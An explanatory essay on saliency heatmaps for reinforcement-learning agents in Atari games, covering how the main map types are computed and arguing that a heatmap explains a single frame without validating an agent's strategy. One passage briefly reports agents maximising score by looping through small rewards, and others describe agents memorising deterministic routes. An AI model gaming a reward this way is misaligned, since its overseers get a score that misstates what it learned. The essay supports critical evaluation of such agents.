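# Saliency Heatmaps and the Validation of Reinforcement Learning Agents

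## Agents, heatmaps, and the difference between explaining and validating

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image laid over a neural network's input that scores each region by its influence on the network's output. When the network plays a video game, the input is the game screen, and the heatmap appears as bright or coloured patches that shift from frame to frame. Researchers use these maps to study agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to act through trial, error and reward. A heatmap could highlight the objects a skilled player would watch whether the agent plays as that player does or has learned a rule that involves those objects but works only in the situations that came up in training. Because the maps are easy to read, an observer may overlook the second possibility.

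### Learning to play from the screen

Reinforcement learning involves an agent (the program that plays) and an environment (the game). At every step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the observation is the image on the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the points just scored. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

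Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents learn a value estimate, a prediction of that return. One common form, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can play well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. In other agents, a network produces a raw score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A heatmap may describe the value estimate or the action scores, so a reader has to know which.

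In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues applied this method to screen images from the Atari 2600, a home console. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts six games in which they reached human-level play. Their better-known 2015 successor, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), used one design for 49 games and beat the human benchmark on 29. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the network as taking in four consecutive frames of 210 by 160 pixels and passing them through three layers of learned filters, which detect local patterns, and then a fully connected layer. The network needs several frames because one frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. After each move, training compares the network's Q-value with the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value on the next screen, and adjusts the weights to reduce the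 squared difference. By 2020 a later agent had succeeded in 57 games.

Such a network receives pixels and a score, not a list of objects. "Ghost" and "pellet" are the observer's words for certain patterns of pixels, and at the start of any inquiry we don't know whether the network has anything that corresponds to them.

### The rules of Ms. Pac-Man

Much of the argument about heatmaps uses Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player steers a yellow figure through a maze of pellets while four ghosts chase it. The player loses a life by touching a ghost and starts a new level by clearing every pellet. The Atari version rotates through four mazes.

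A few pellets, called power pellets, briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the player can eat the ghosts while they are blue. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) lists the points as 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the first to fourth ghost eaten. Bonus fruits, which appear twice a level, are worth between 100 and 5,000. A power pellet followed by all four ghosts is therefore worth 3,050 points, compared with 2,400 for all 240 ordinary pellets in the maze of the original Pac-Man. The time for eating ghosts shrinks as the arcade game goes on, with occasional increases, according to *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*, a survey of research on the two games by Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues.

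So the right response to a ghost reverses when the player eats a power pellet, and the ghost's change of colour shows this. A human player learns this within minutes. Whether an agent has reason to learn it depends on details of its training that a spectator does not see. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of the software on which most Atari agents train, that DQN's designers kept only the sign of each reward (+1, 0 or −1). Under that scheme the fourth ghost, at 1,600 points, counts as much as one ordinary pellet. The game also deducts no points for dying, so death matters to the agent only through the points it will no longer collect. Van Seijen and colleagues added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost when they trained their agent.

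### What a high score leaves open

A general strategy is a policy that keeps responding correctly when the features that matter to the task are rearranged. A brittle heuristic is a rule that earns reward in training through a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers can list the features that matter, such as the positions of ghosts, pellets and walls, rearrange them without changing the rules of the game, and see whether the agent still plays well. In the unaltered game, both kinds of policy may take the same actions and earn the same score, so a high score alone cannot distinguish them. Both labels also need a stated range of changes over which they apply, because a policy might cope with ghosts in any position and still fail in a new maze.

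The ghosts in the original 1980 Pac-Man were deterministic, so the same moves always drew the same pursuit, and players could buy strategy guides with fixed routes to memorise. Someone who had learned a route could get a very high score with little idea of how to escape a ghost in an unfamiliar spot. Rohlfshagen and colleagues recount that Ms. Pac-Man made the ghosts unpredictable, so players had to improvise. The Atari emulator that researchers use partly removes this unpredictability because its random number generator always starts from the same seed, so a given sequence of actions leads to the same outcome every time.

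Van Seijen and colleagues exploited this deliberately. They gave their agent a memory that recorded any sequence of actions that had cleared a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the same level recurred. In under 3,000 games the agent reached 999,990 points, the most the counter can display, compared with the human record they cite of 266,330. They state that the memory "does not generalise".

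A program named the Brute illustrates the same point across several games. It stores its past play as a tree and follows the best history found so far. In Space Invaders, Machado and colleagues measured an average of 1,432 points for the Brute and 673 for DQN. They then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", where the emulator had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute fell to 148, while DQN scored 687. In Asterix, the Brute dropped from 6,909 to 308 and DQN only from 3,501 to 3,123. Even without sticky actions, DQN beat the Brute in three of the five games. Both programs trained as well as played with sticky actions in the second experiment, so the comparison tests what each method can learn in a slightly unpredictable game, not how a finished policy handles a new situation.

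That limit matters for DQN. Sticky actions disturb timing and leave the layout alone. An agent that survives them must be reacting to the screen, but it could still be reacting through a coincidence of the training games. A harsher check is to start play from random points along a recorded human game. The figures for Ms. Pac-Man that van Seijen and colleagues collected look like this:

| Player | Usual start | Random start |
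|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| DQN | 2,311 | 764 |
| Dueling network, a 2016 successor to DQN | 6,284 | 2,251 |
| Van Seijen and colleagues' agent, without the replay memory | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Random moves | 308 | 198 |

DQN loses two thirds of its score, while the human tester loses about 2%. Some loss is expected because a later start can leave fewer points to win, and the two human figures come from different papers, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The agent that held up best had an advantage over the others because its designers extracted the position of every object from the screen and gave each object its own value estimate.

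Scores have another weakness, unrelated to memorising. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human would call the goal.

### Explanation and validation

If the score does not settle how an agent plays, the obvious next step is to look inside the agent, and a heatmap seems to offer an easy way to do that. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which much later work takes as its starting point, Lipton (2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when the number they can measure fails to capture what they care about in use. A good argument for heatmaps is that a test only measures what somebody thought to test. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, retell the case of a hospital whose automated hiring filter accepted only people with computer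 programming experience, when the job was to enter patient data. No standard fairness metric would detect that, but an explanation might have exposed it. Similarly, a bright patch on the score counter in a heatmap could alert a researcher to a trick that no planned test would have caught.

In this section, an explanation is an account of why the agent acted as it did. Validation is evidence that a stated claim about the agent holds over a stated range of situations.

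Suppose a college rejects an applicant and writes to her that the others showed more leadership. She may well accept this explanation, but it doesn't validate the claim that the college selects for leadership, because a college that discriminated against her could send the same letter. Lipton recalls that journalists and social scientists have found admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" that in fact disguised racial or gender discrimination. To validate the claim, somebody would have to compare the college's decisions, over a definite set of years, on applicants with similar records of leadership but different race or sex.

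An explanation can be false, as the letter was. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation, such as a saliency map, reflects what the network actually uses. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes this from whether the explanation satisfies the people who receive it. But even a faithful explanation covers only the decision it explains. If the college really did decide this case on leadership, it might still decide the next one on something else. A perfectly faithful heatmap of one frame shows what influenced one output, while the claim that "the agent avoids ghosts wherever they are" covers thousands of frames for which nobody has drawn a heatmap.

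Lipton gives a reason to expect this of heatmaps in particular. He divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a model that already exists. A model can be transparent in three ways: a person might be able to step through the whole computation in reasonable time (simulatability), each input, parameter and calculation might have an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or there might be proofs about how the training procedure behaves (algorithmic transparency). A network like DQN has little of any of these, though people can make sense of its inputs, which are pixels, and this is a large part of why heatmaps are so easy to read. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations. Lipton illustrates them with a map of a deep Q-network, and warns that each is "a local explanation only" and that moving a single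 pixel may change the map a great deal.

On this view, post-hoc explanation still has value, because it is the only kind people can give of their own decisions and it does not force anyone to build a weaker model. Lipton asks anyone who offers such an explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence that it meets that objective. A system by Krening and colleagues, which he discusses, shows what can happen otherwise. One model learned to act by reinforcement learning, and a second learned to put the first model's strategy into words by matching human players' explanations. The second model was rewarded for sounding like a player, so its output could be plausible and still misdescribe what the first model did. Eight years later, Madsen and colleagues argued that neither post-hoc methods nor models built to be interpretable had delivered consistently faithful explanations.

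### Assurance and persuasion

In 2020 a group of researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, sorted interpretability methods by the goals people pursue with them. Two of those goals are uncomfortably similar. Assurance of properties means giving grounds to believe that a model has some property. The strongest form is a formal proof, while a weaker form may be a visualisation that implies the property. Persuasion of properties aims only to convince a person, such as an auditor or a customer, whether or not the visualisation represents the model truthfully. The group warned that researchers could produce attractive visualisations that seem to show a model doing the right thing but do not depend on the model's parameters. They worried that this could happen by accident when nobody checks the method, and they named saliency maps as a possible case.

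The distinction between explaining and validating is useful, but it does not separate good heatmaps from bad ones, because the same heatmap can serve either goal. The two are hardest to tell apart in the weak form of assurance, where a heatmap is taken to imply that the agent has some property. Using the heatmap this way counts as validation only if someone has checked that the agent has that property.

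In a companion post, Robert Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) consider possible uses for such work. One is an audit, in which people inspect a finished model with interpretability tools before deploying it. An audit that relies on how persuasive an explanation is would approve models it should reject. Kirk and his coauthors also observed that little of this work dealt with reinforcement learning agents at the time.

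The Alignment Forum group distrusted the feeling of having understood a model and wanted to see that understanding produce a result. One test they suggested is to let a person study the explanations, then take the model away and ask for an input that will make it behave in a particular way. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent, this would mean giving someone heatmaps, asking them to draw a maze in which the agent will turn towards a ghost, and then running the agent in it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a similar shift in his own team, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on tasks with results that an experiment can check.

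## How a saliency map is computed for a game-playing agent

Two heatmaps of the same frame can highlight different things and both be correct, because they may measure different quantities. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of how researchers use these maps, sorts them into four families. Gradient maps show how steeply an output changes as each pixel changes. Perturbation maps show how much corrupting a small region of the image changes the output, and object maps do the same for a whole object. Attention maps show weights that the network itself computes while it plays.

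### Gradient maps

Gradient maps came to games from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score S that a network gives to a class such as "dog". In a linear model this is easy, because each pixel has a fixed weight. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

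S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is a derivative, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has red, green and blue channels. Changing a pixel slightly would alter the score a lot if that pixel is bright in the map. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes all of these in a single backward pass, so the map takes very little computation.

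Computing a saliency map for a game-playing agent requires choosing which output to differentiate. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) used two outputs of their dueling network, the successor to DQN. The network splits each Q-value into V(s), the value of the situation, and A(s, a), the advantage of one action over the others. They drew one map from |∇V(s)| and another from |∇A(s, a)| for the best action. In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map stayed mostly dark until a car was immediately in front.

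The choice of which stream to map can matter in practice. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, built an agent of the same two-stream kind that scored well despite several bugs. They saw strong but chaotic gradients on the value side only when they mapped the streams separately, and this led them to two programming mistakes there that a map of the advantage stream alone would not have revealed.

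What the viewer sees also depends on which derivatives are shown and how their brightness is scaled. An agent that takes in four stacked frames has a separate derivative for each pixel of each frame, and Rosynski and colleagues normally show only those for the last frame. When they scaled each frame separately, a patch was bright only relative to the rest of its frame, and the highlights flashed from one frame to the next. Scaling over the whole video made the transitions smoother but left some frames dim.

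A gradient's main weakness is that it measures only the effect of a tiny change. If a network's output barely moves when a ghost fades by 1% but would move a great deal if the ghost vanished, the derivative at the ghost's pixels is close to zero and the ghost stays dark on the map. Gradients are also hard to read. Rosynski and colleagues found plain gradients so noisy that they considered them poorly suited to debugging. They got their best results from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

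Grad-CAM, another variant, works from the network's feature maps Aₖ, the grids of responses that its learned filters produce. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the screen. A bright area therefore marks a place where filters that favour the output responded strongly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose this method because it gives sharper maps than gradients and needs less computation than perturbation.

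Researchers still use the plain gradient, sometimes for maps that no person will look at. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that takes the gradient of Q with respect to the image, keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The aim is to focus the network on the parts of the scene that matter for what happens next.

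### Perturbation maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that the change a gradient describes often makes no physical sense, because moving an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something no game would show. They preferred to make a specific, visible change to the frame and measure its effect.

Their agents are of the actor-critic type. One network has two outputs, the "actor", which is a logit for every action, and the "critic", which is a value estimate V. The network also has a memory, called an LSTM, that carries information from earlier frames. To map the frame at time t, the method goes through these steps:

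1. Make a blurred copy of the frame, A(I), using a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a location (i, j) and build a mask M that is strongest there and fades out around it as a Gaussian with variance 25, which means a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two images, pixel by pixel: Φ = I × (1 − M) + A(I) × M. The result is blurred near (i, j) and unchanged far away.
4. Run the network on Φ, leaving all the earlier frames as they were, and record the new logits u′ and the new value V′.
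5. Compute a score for the actor, S = ½‖u − u′‖², and a score for the critic, S = ½(V − V′)².
6. Move to the next location and repeat. Then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and lay it over the frame, usually in blue for the actor and red for the critic.

The expression ‖u − u′‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the logits across all actions. A bright blue patch therefore marks where blurring changes the logits a lot in total, and a bright red patch marks where it changes the agent's estimate of its future reward.

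Blacking out a patch would be simpler than blurring it, but a solid square adds new edges and a new colour, which the network may react to. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain. They also link their score to the gradient. The difference u − u′ approximates a derivative in the direction of the blurred image, and they suspect that this restriction to one direction makes their maps easier to read. They use logits instead of the final probabilities because logits gave sharper maps.

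This method takes far more computation than a gradient. The network's input is an 80 by 80 pixel version of each frame. Scoring every pixel would require 6,400 blurred frames, so Greydanus and colleagues sample every fifth pixel in both directions, which gives a 16 by 16 grid and 256 blurred frames per map. The network runs once on each blurred frame and once on the intact frame. A clip of 2,000 frames, the length they used to study their strongest agents, requires 512,000 blurred frames. Sampling also makes the map less detailed. The network's image has half the resolution of the original, so neighbouring samples are about ten screen pixels apart, and the smooth glow between them is interpolated.

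A map's brightness also depends partly on how it is displayed. Greydanus's code (2017), which has the same title as the paper, multiplies each map by a hand-set "fudge factor" before displaying it. The factor is 200 for the actor and 100 for the critic in the perturbation maps, and 1 and 15 in the gradient maps beside them. Because the factors differ, seeing more blue (actor) than red (critic) does not show that the frame mattered more to the actor.

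Other perturbation methods keep the same loop but alter the image in different ways. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares several. Occlusion sensitivity slides a plain patch, for example a black one, across the frame and measures the drop in the agent's confidence. RISE uses a large set of random masks. LIME first divides the image into segments of similar pixels. A region's measured influence depends on how the image is altered, so a different kind of alteration may give a different map.

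### Object maps

A blur has no regard for where one object ends and another begins, and a viewer of the resulting map has to guess whether a glow belongs to the ghost or to the pellet next to it. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed whole objects instead. Their program finds them by template matching. It takes a small picture of, say, a ghost, slides it over the screen and computes at each position how similar the two are. For every object it finds, the program paints over the object in the background colour, which gives an altered frame sₒ, and computes

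w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where a is the action that the agent chose on the original frame. Unlike the score of Greydanus and colleagues, w has a sign. If painting out a ghost raises the expected return of going left from 40 to 55, then w = −15, and Iyer and colleagues call the ghost a "bad" object for that move. If painting out a pellet lowers the return from 40 to 38, the pellet gets +2 and is a "good" object. The shade of each object on the map shows its w, so the viewer can tell the two apart.

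The reported count is 2k runs of the network for a frame with k objects, but k + 1 runs are enough because Q(s, a) is the same for every object and only has to be computed once. Either way, the amount of computation is modest unless the maze is full of pellets and each one counts as a separate object.

Iyer and colleagues show both kinds of map for one frame of Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent is about to go right. The gradient map is blurry, while the object map shows separate objects in different shades. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a Ms. Pac-Man frame to explain the difference. The object map includes only objects for which someone has supplied a template, so without a template for the score counter, it cannot show that the agent relies on the counter. The gradient map covers the whole frame.

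### Attention maps

The methods described so far probe a finished agent from outside. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built the map into the agent. At every step, their network must assign a weight to each part of the screen that determines how much information it takes from there, and the map shows those weights.

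The network first passes the frame, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, through layers of learned filters and a layer with its own memory. This produces a grid of 27 by 20 cells, with 128 numbers in each cell. The network splits these into a "key" of 8 numbers, used to find the cell, and a "value" of 120 numbers, the content that the cell can pass on. This "value" is different from the value estimate V. The network then appends the same 64 fixed numbers to both the key and the value. These encode the cell's position on the grid and are made from products of cosines and similar waves of several frequencies. Each key then has 72 numbers and each value has 184.

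A second memory, an LSTM at the top of the network, decides what to look for. Its state after the previous step goes into a small network that produces four "queries" of 72 numbers each. The rest happens separately for each query q:

- For every cell (i, j), multiply the query and the key number by number and add up the products. The sum, Ãᵢⱼ = Σ qₗKᵢⱼₗ, is large when the key matches the query.
- Turn the 540 sums into weights with a softmax over the whole grid: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Ãᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(Ã). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
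- Multiply each cell's value by its weight and add up all the cells: answer = Σ AᵢⱼVᵢⱼ.

The softmax exaggerates differences. If a grid had only three cells, with sums of 5, 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The attention map is the grid of weights A, enlarged and laid over the frame. Each frame has four maps, one for each query. A bright cell contributes a large share of the answer.

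The LSTM receives only the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward before it produces the logits and the value estimate. The grid holds 27 × 20 × 128 = 69,120 numbers, and the answers hold 4 × 184 = 736, about 1% as many. If a cell has a weight near zero in all four maps, its content hardly affects the decision at that step. Mott and colleagues call this a bottleneck. Unlike a gradient map, an attention map shows weights that are part of the computation that picks the action. Summing the cells would erase their positions without the 64 location numbers. With those numbers, a query can be used to find where something is, what is at a given place, or a mixture of both.

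Even with the bottleneck, the agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 407% of the human benchmark, compared with 285% for a similar network without attention.

Going by the filter sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each cell draws on a patch of roughly 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame. The memory in the early layers adds information from previous frames and, over time, from outside that patch. A bright cell on top of a ghost may therefore contain information about the pellet beside it, or about where the ghost was a moment ago. The weights also don't show what the LSTM does with the answer.

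Two related designs do not use queries from memory. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) add a module to Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. The module computes two importance maps over a 7 by 7 grid of features and multiplies the features by them. Because it does not sum over the cells, the later layers still receive the whole grid with its layout intact, without the bottleneck in Mott and colleagues' design. Enlarging a 7 by 7 map to the size of the screen would put the highlights in the wrong places, since each cell draws on an area larger than its own square. Yang and colleagues instead take the highest importance score in each map, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and highlight every pixel where the gradient is not zero. A highlighted pixel is therefore one that can affect the highest importance score, but not necessarily the action.

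*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) uses a single map of positive weights that need not add up to 1, and draws each weight as a patch covering all the pixels that feed into its cell. The experiments show that making the map more readable can lower the agent's score. With the usual filters, the agent averaged 6,634 points in Beam Rider, about the same as an agent without attention (6,949), but the maps were coarse. Finer filters gave crisp maps and an average of 866. The researchers attribute part of that drop to summing over the cells, which the finer version needed to fit into memory. When they added the same summing to the agent with the usual filters, its score fell to 3,356. They did not try the location numbers that Mott and colleagues use to fix this problem.

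### What the scores leave out

All of these methods compress a change in a large network into one number per location, and the compression loses things that a viewer may want to know. The squared difference of Greydanus and colleagues is the clearest case. Imagine an agent with four moves and logits of 2 for left, 1 for right, and 0 for up and down. The softmax gives left a probability of 61%. Blurring three different places might have these effects:

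| Effect of the blur on the logits | Saliency score | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| Left falls by 1 | 0.5 | 37% |
| Left rises by 1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| All four rise by 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |

The three places would be equally bright, even though the first made the agent more likely to go left, the second made it less likely to, and the third had no effect on its behaviour. When Mott and colleagues made perturbation maps of their own agent, they compared probabilities instead of logits, which would turn the third place dark. The first two would still light up, and the map would not show that they have opposite effects.

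Object maps keep the sign but have a related problem, because they score only the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever the move. The expected return of the bishop move therefore drops, and both the object score and the squared difference mark the queen as important. The squared difference also marks a black pawn, because removing it would make a different bishop move more attractive, although the value of the chosen move would not change.

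Puri and colleagues propose an alternative, SARFA, which combines two measurements. The first, Δp, is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action, calculated from the Q-values. A change that affects all actions equally gives Δp = 0, which solves the problem with the queen. The second measurement covers only the other actions and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure how much their probabilities shift relative to one another. They convert D to K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when nothing shifts and approaches 0 as the shift grows. The score is the harmonic mean, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either part is low. If we treat the logits in the table as Q-values, the first place scores 0.39 and the third scores 0. The second place makes Δp negative, which does not fit the range of 0 to 1 that they give for the score. SARFA therefore identifies places that support the chosen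 move, but it has no proper way to score places that count against it.

Methods that perturb one region at a time also miss redundant features. If either of two pellets is enough to send the agent left, blurring one barely changes the agent's output because the other is still there, so both stay dark on the saliency map.

Each saliency map describes a single frame. According to Beylier and colleagues, the usual practice is to draw maps for a few isolated frames of a trained agent and interpret its strategy by eye. They instead label the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames, add up the relevance that falls on each object, and track the averages through training. This gives a profile of the agent over many situations, though they warn that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses an object. A map of the current frame can also miss information the agent holds in memory. To measure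 the effect of memory separately, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory state by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, but they note that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

The last gap concerns decisions that depend on something being absent from the screen. An agent in Ms. Pac-Man may enter a corridor because there is no ghost in it. Mott and colleagues point out that perturbation maps cannot reveal this, because blurring a stretch of plain black leaves it unchanged, and the score is zero however much the emptiness mattered. An object map has no object there to paint out. A gradient map may highlight the empty corridor, but it measures the effect of slightly brighter pixels, not of a ghost. An attention map can also be bright there if the agent takes information from those cells,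 but it doesn't show which object would have changed the agent's decision. To find out how the agent would respond to a ghost in the corridor, a researcher has to draw one there.

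## The Pac-Man power pellet argument, premise by premise

Suppose an observer watches a trained agent play Ms. Pac-Man with a heatmap laid over the screen. Two ghosts close in on Ms. Pac-Man, and the heatmap brightens over the nearest power pellet. She turns towards the pellet, eats it and chases the ghosts, which are now blue. The observer concludes that the agent understands what power pellets are for.

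This clip is an illustration and does not come from a particular agent. The observer's conclusion could be true, but inferring it from a bright patch takes several steps, and the heatmap supports fewer of them than it seems to.

### Published readings of the same kind

Researchers have interpreted real agents in much the same way. In an early paper on object maps, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017) list power pellets among the objects an agent should tell apart. They suggest that an agent that can do this could potentially explain its actions as people do.

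Yang and colleagues' agent computes two importance maps, and they call the region each one marks a "gaze". In Ms. Pac-Man, the right gaze stays on the player's figure, while the left gaze moves between ghosts, fruit and other places of interest. When the figure chases three blue ghosts, they write that the left gaze "locks in on its prey". When the figure enters a warp tunnel, which connects opposite sides of the maze, the left gaze is already at the exit. They take this to suggest that the agent has planning in its "mind". In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice blocks, the gaze keeps returning to the half-built igloo, and they find it intuitive that the agent "understands" the logic of the game. The quotation marks around "mind" and "understands" are theirs, so they had some reservations about the words. The agent averaged 7,219 points in Ms. Pac-Man, less than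 half the human tester's score.

Mott and colleagues describe bright areas that extend from the player's figure along the maze's corridors. They interpret these as the agent scanning paths it might take and checking that no ghosts are ahead. They observe that when there is a ghost, the agent produces or follows another path. They caution that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

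None of these passages contains the exact claim about power pellets. The one about blue ghosts comes closest, because the ghosts appear in the second half of the clip. But all of the readings are inferences from where a map is bright to what the agent is trying to do, like the observer's.

### The inference written out

The observer's reasoning needs four premises:

1. The heatmap is faithful, so the bright patch marks pixels that the network really uses.
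2. What the network responds to in that patch is the object a person sees there, the power pellet.
3. Because the pellet influences the decision, the agent is using it for the right purpose, which is to make the ghosts edible.
4. The agent would use power pellets the same way in situations that the observer has not seen.

If all four premises hold, the agent has a general strategy for power pellets. The heatmap shows only a location and a brightness. The observer fills in the rest from knowing how the game works, probably without noticing.

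### Whether the map is faithful

A heatmap can look sensible for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. A power pellet is a large dot on a plain background, so a method that merely picks out conspicuous shapes would tend to highlight it whether or not the agent relied on it. This concern is realistic, since most of the saliency methods tested on image classifiers in one benchmark did no better than a random choice of pixels. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, described the benchmark in May 2020.

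A map can also fail to highlight a pellet that matters. Power pellets flash, as Li and colleagues mention. If a pellet is invisible in a frame, a perturbation map is made by blurring only background at that spot, so the spot stays dark on the map. The agent may still be heading for the pellet because it appeared in an earlier frame.

A better method could fix these faults. The remaining objections apply even to a perfectly faithful map, so from here on we assume that the map is faithful.

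### What the bright patch contains

The patch over the pellet also covers a stretch of corridor and a particular location in the maze. Power pellets are in the same few places every time a maze appears. In training, "there is a power pellet" and "there is a large dot near the lower left corner" are therefore true in the same frames, so a network that responds to a large dot in that location will look as if it responds to power pellets.

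Yang and colleagues' account of one failed attempt to finish a level shows how much the observer has to infer. In the first frame, the left gaze is on the last pellet in the maze. A few steps later, a red ghost is at the same spot, and they say the figure turns away because the gaze detects the ghost. In the last frame, the ghost hides the pellet completely, but they say the gaze stays on the pellet. The gaze marks much the same area throughout, while its label changes from pellet to ghost and back depending on which explains the figure's movements.

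The same question arises in Breakout, where skilled players dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reports that when the tunnel moved, the bright patch on the tunnel did not move with it, even though the patch suggests that the agent aims at tunnels.

An object map narrows the possibilities, because the program paints out the pellet and leaves the corridor unchanged. If the expected return changes, the pellet's pixels matter. But we still don't know whether the network treats the pellet as a power pellet, as one more dot to eat, or as a landmark.

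### Whether influence shows the right use

Suppose the network does respond to the pellet itself. A saliency score measures how much the pellet affects the output, but the pellet can strongly affect an agent that uses it wrongly.

Take three imaginary agents with four moves, whose logits are listed in the order left, right, up, down. Agent A moves towards the pellet. Agent B moves left whenever any pellet is visible, wherever it is. Agent C always moves left and ignores pellets. There is one pellet on the screen. Blurring it away reduces A's and B's logits to (0, 0, 0, 0) and leaves C's unchanged. With Greydanus and colleagues' squared-difference score, S, the results are:

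| Agent | Logits, pellet on the left | S | Logits, pellet on the right | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the pellet | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B: left if any pellet is visible | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| C: always left | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

For example, when the pellet is on the right, only A's second logit changes, so S = ½(0 − 0)² + ½(2 − 0)² = 2. A and B have matching heatmaps in both frames, with a bright pellet on the left in the first and an equally bright pellet on the right in the second. Yet in the second frame, A moves towards the pellet with a probability of 71%, and B moves away from it with the same probability.

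More refined scores don't distinguish the two agents either. If we treat the logits as Q-values, the signed score of an object map is 2 − 0 = 2 for both agents in both frames, so the pellet counts as a "good" object even when B is moving away from it. SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed to pick out support for the chosen move, is 0.63 in all four cases. A map of the effect on each action separately would show the difference when the pellet is on the right, but so would watching which way the agent goes.

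When the pellet is on the left, all three agents make the same move with the same probability, but the heatmap rules out C. An observer who starts with one-third confidence in each agent should, after seeing the bright pellet, drop C and put one half on A and one half on B. The heatmap is therefore evidence for A, the agent that plays properly, but it is equally strong evidence for B, and more heatmaps of the same kind won't make either more likely than the other. By contrast, when the pellet is on the right, a single move to the right is about seven times as likely from A as from B.

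People make the mistake, I suspect, because B does not occur to them, so ruling out C seems to leave only A. (B is a strange way to play, but training rewards points and doesn't penalise strangeness.)

The power pellet has its own version of B. One agent might have learned that eating the pellet makes ghosts edible, and might save it until ghosts are near. Another might have two unconnected habits, going to the nearest dot it can reach and chasing anything blue that moves. In the clip, ghosts cut the second agent off from the other dots, so the power pellet matters more to its decision and the patch brightens. It eats the pellet, the ghosts turn blue, and it chases them. Both agents produce the observer's clip, but only the first has learned that the pellet makes ghosts edible.

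How strongly training favours the first agent depends on the rewards. Yang and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect as DQN's scheme. A power pellet and all four ghosts together count for no more than five ordinary pellets, instead of 305. The agent whose gaze "locks in on its prey" therefore had much less incentive to plan a ghost hunt than a human player has. It still had some, because a Q-value includes later rewards, and eating a power pellet near ghosts leads to more rewards.

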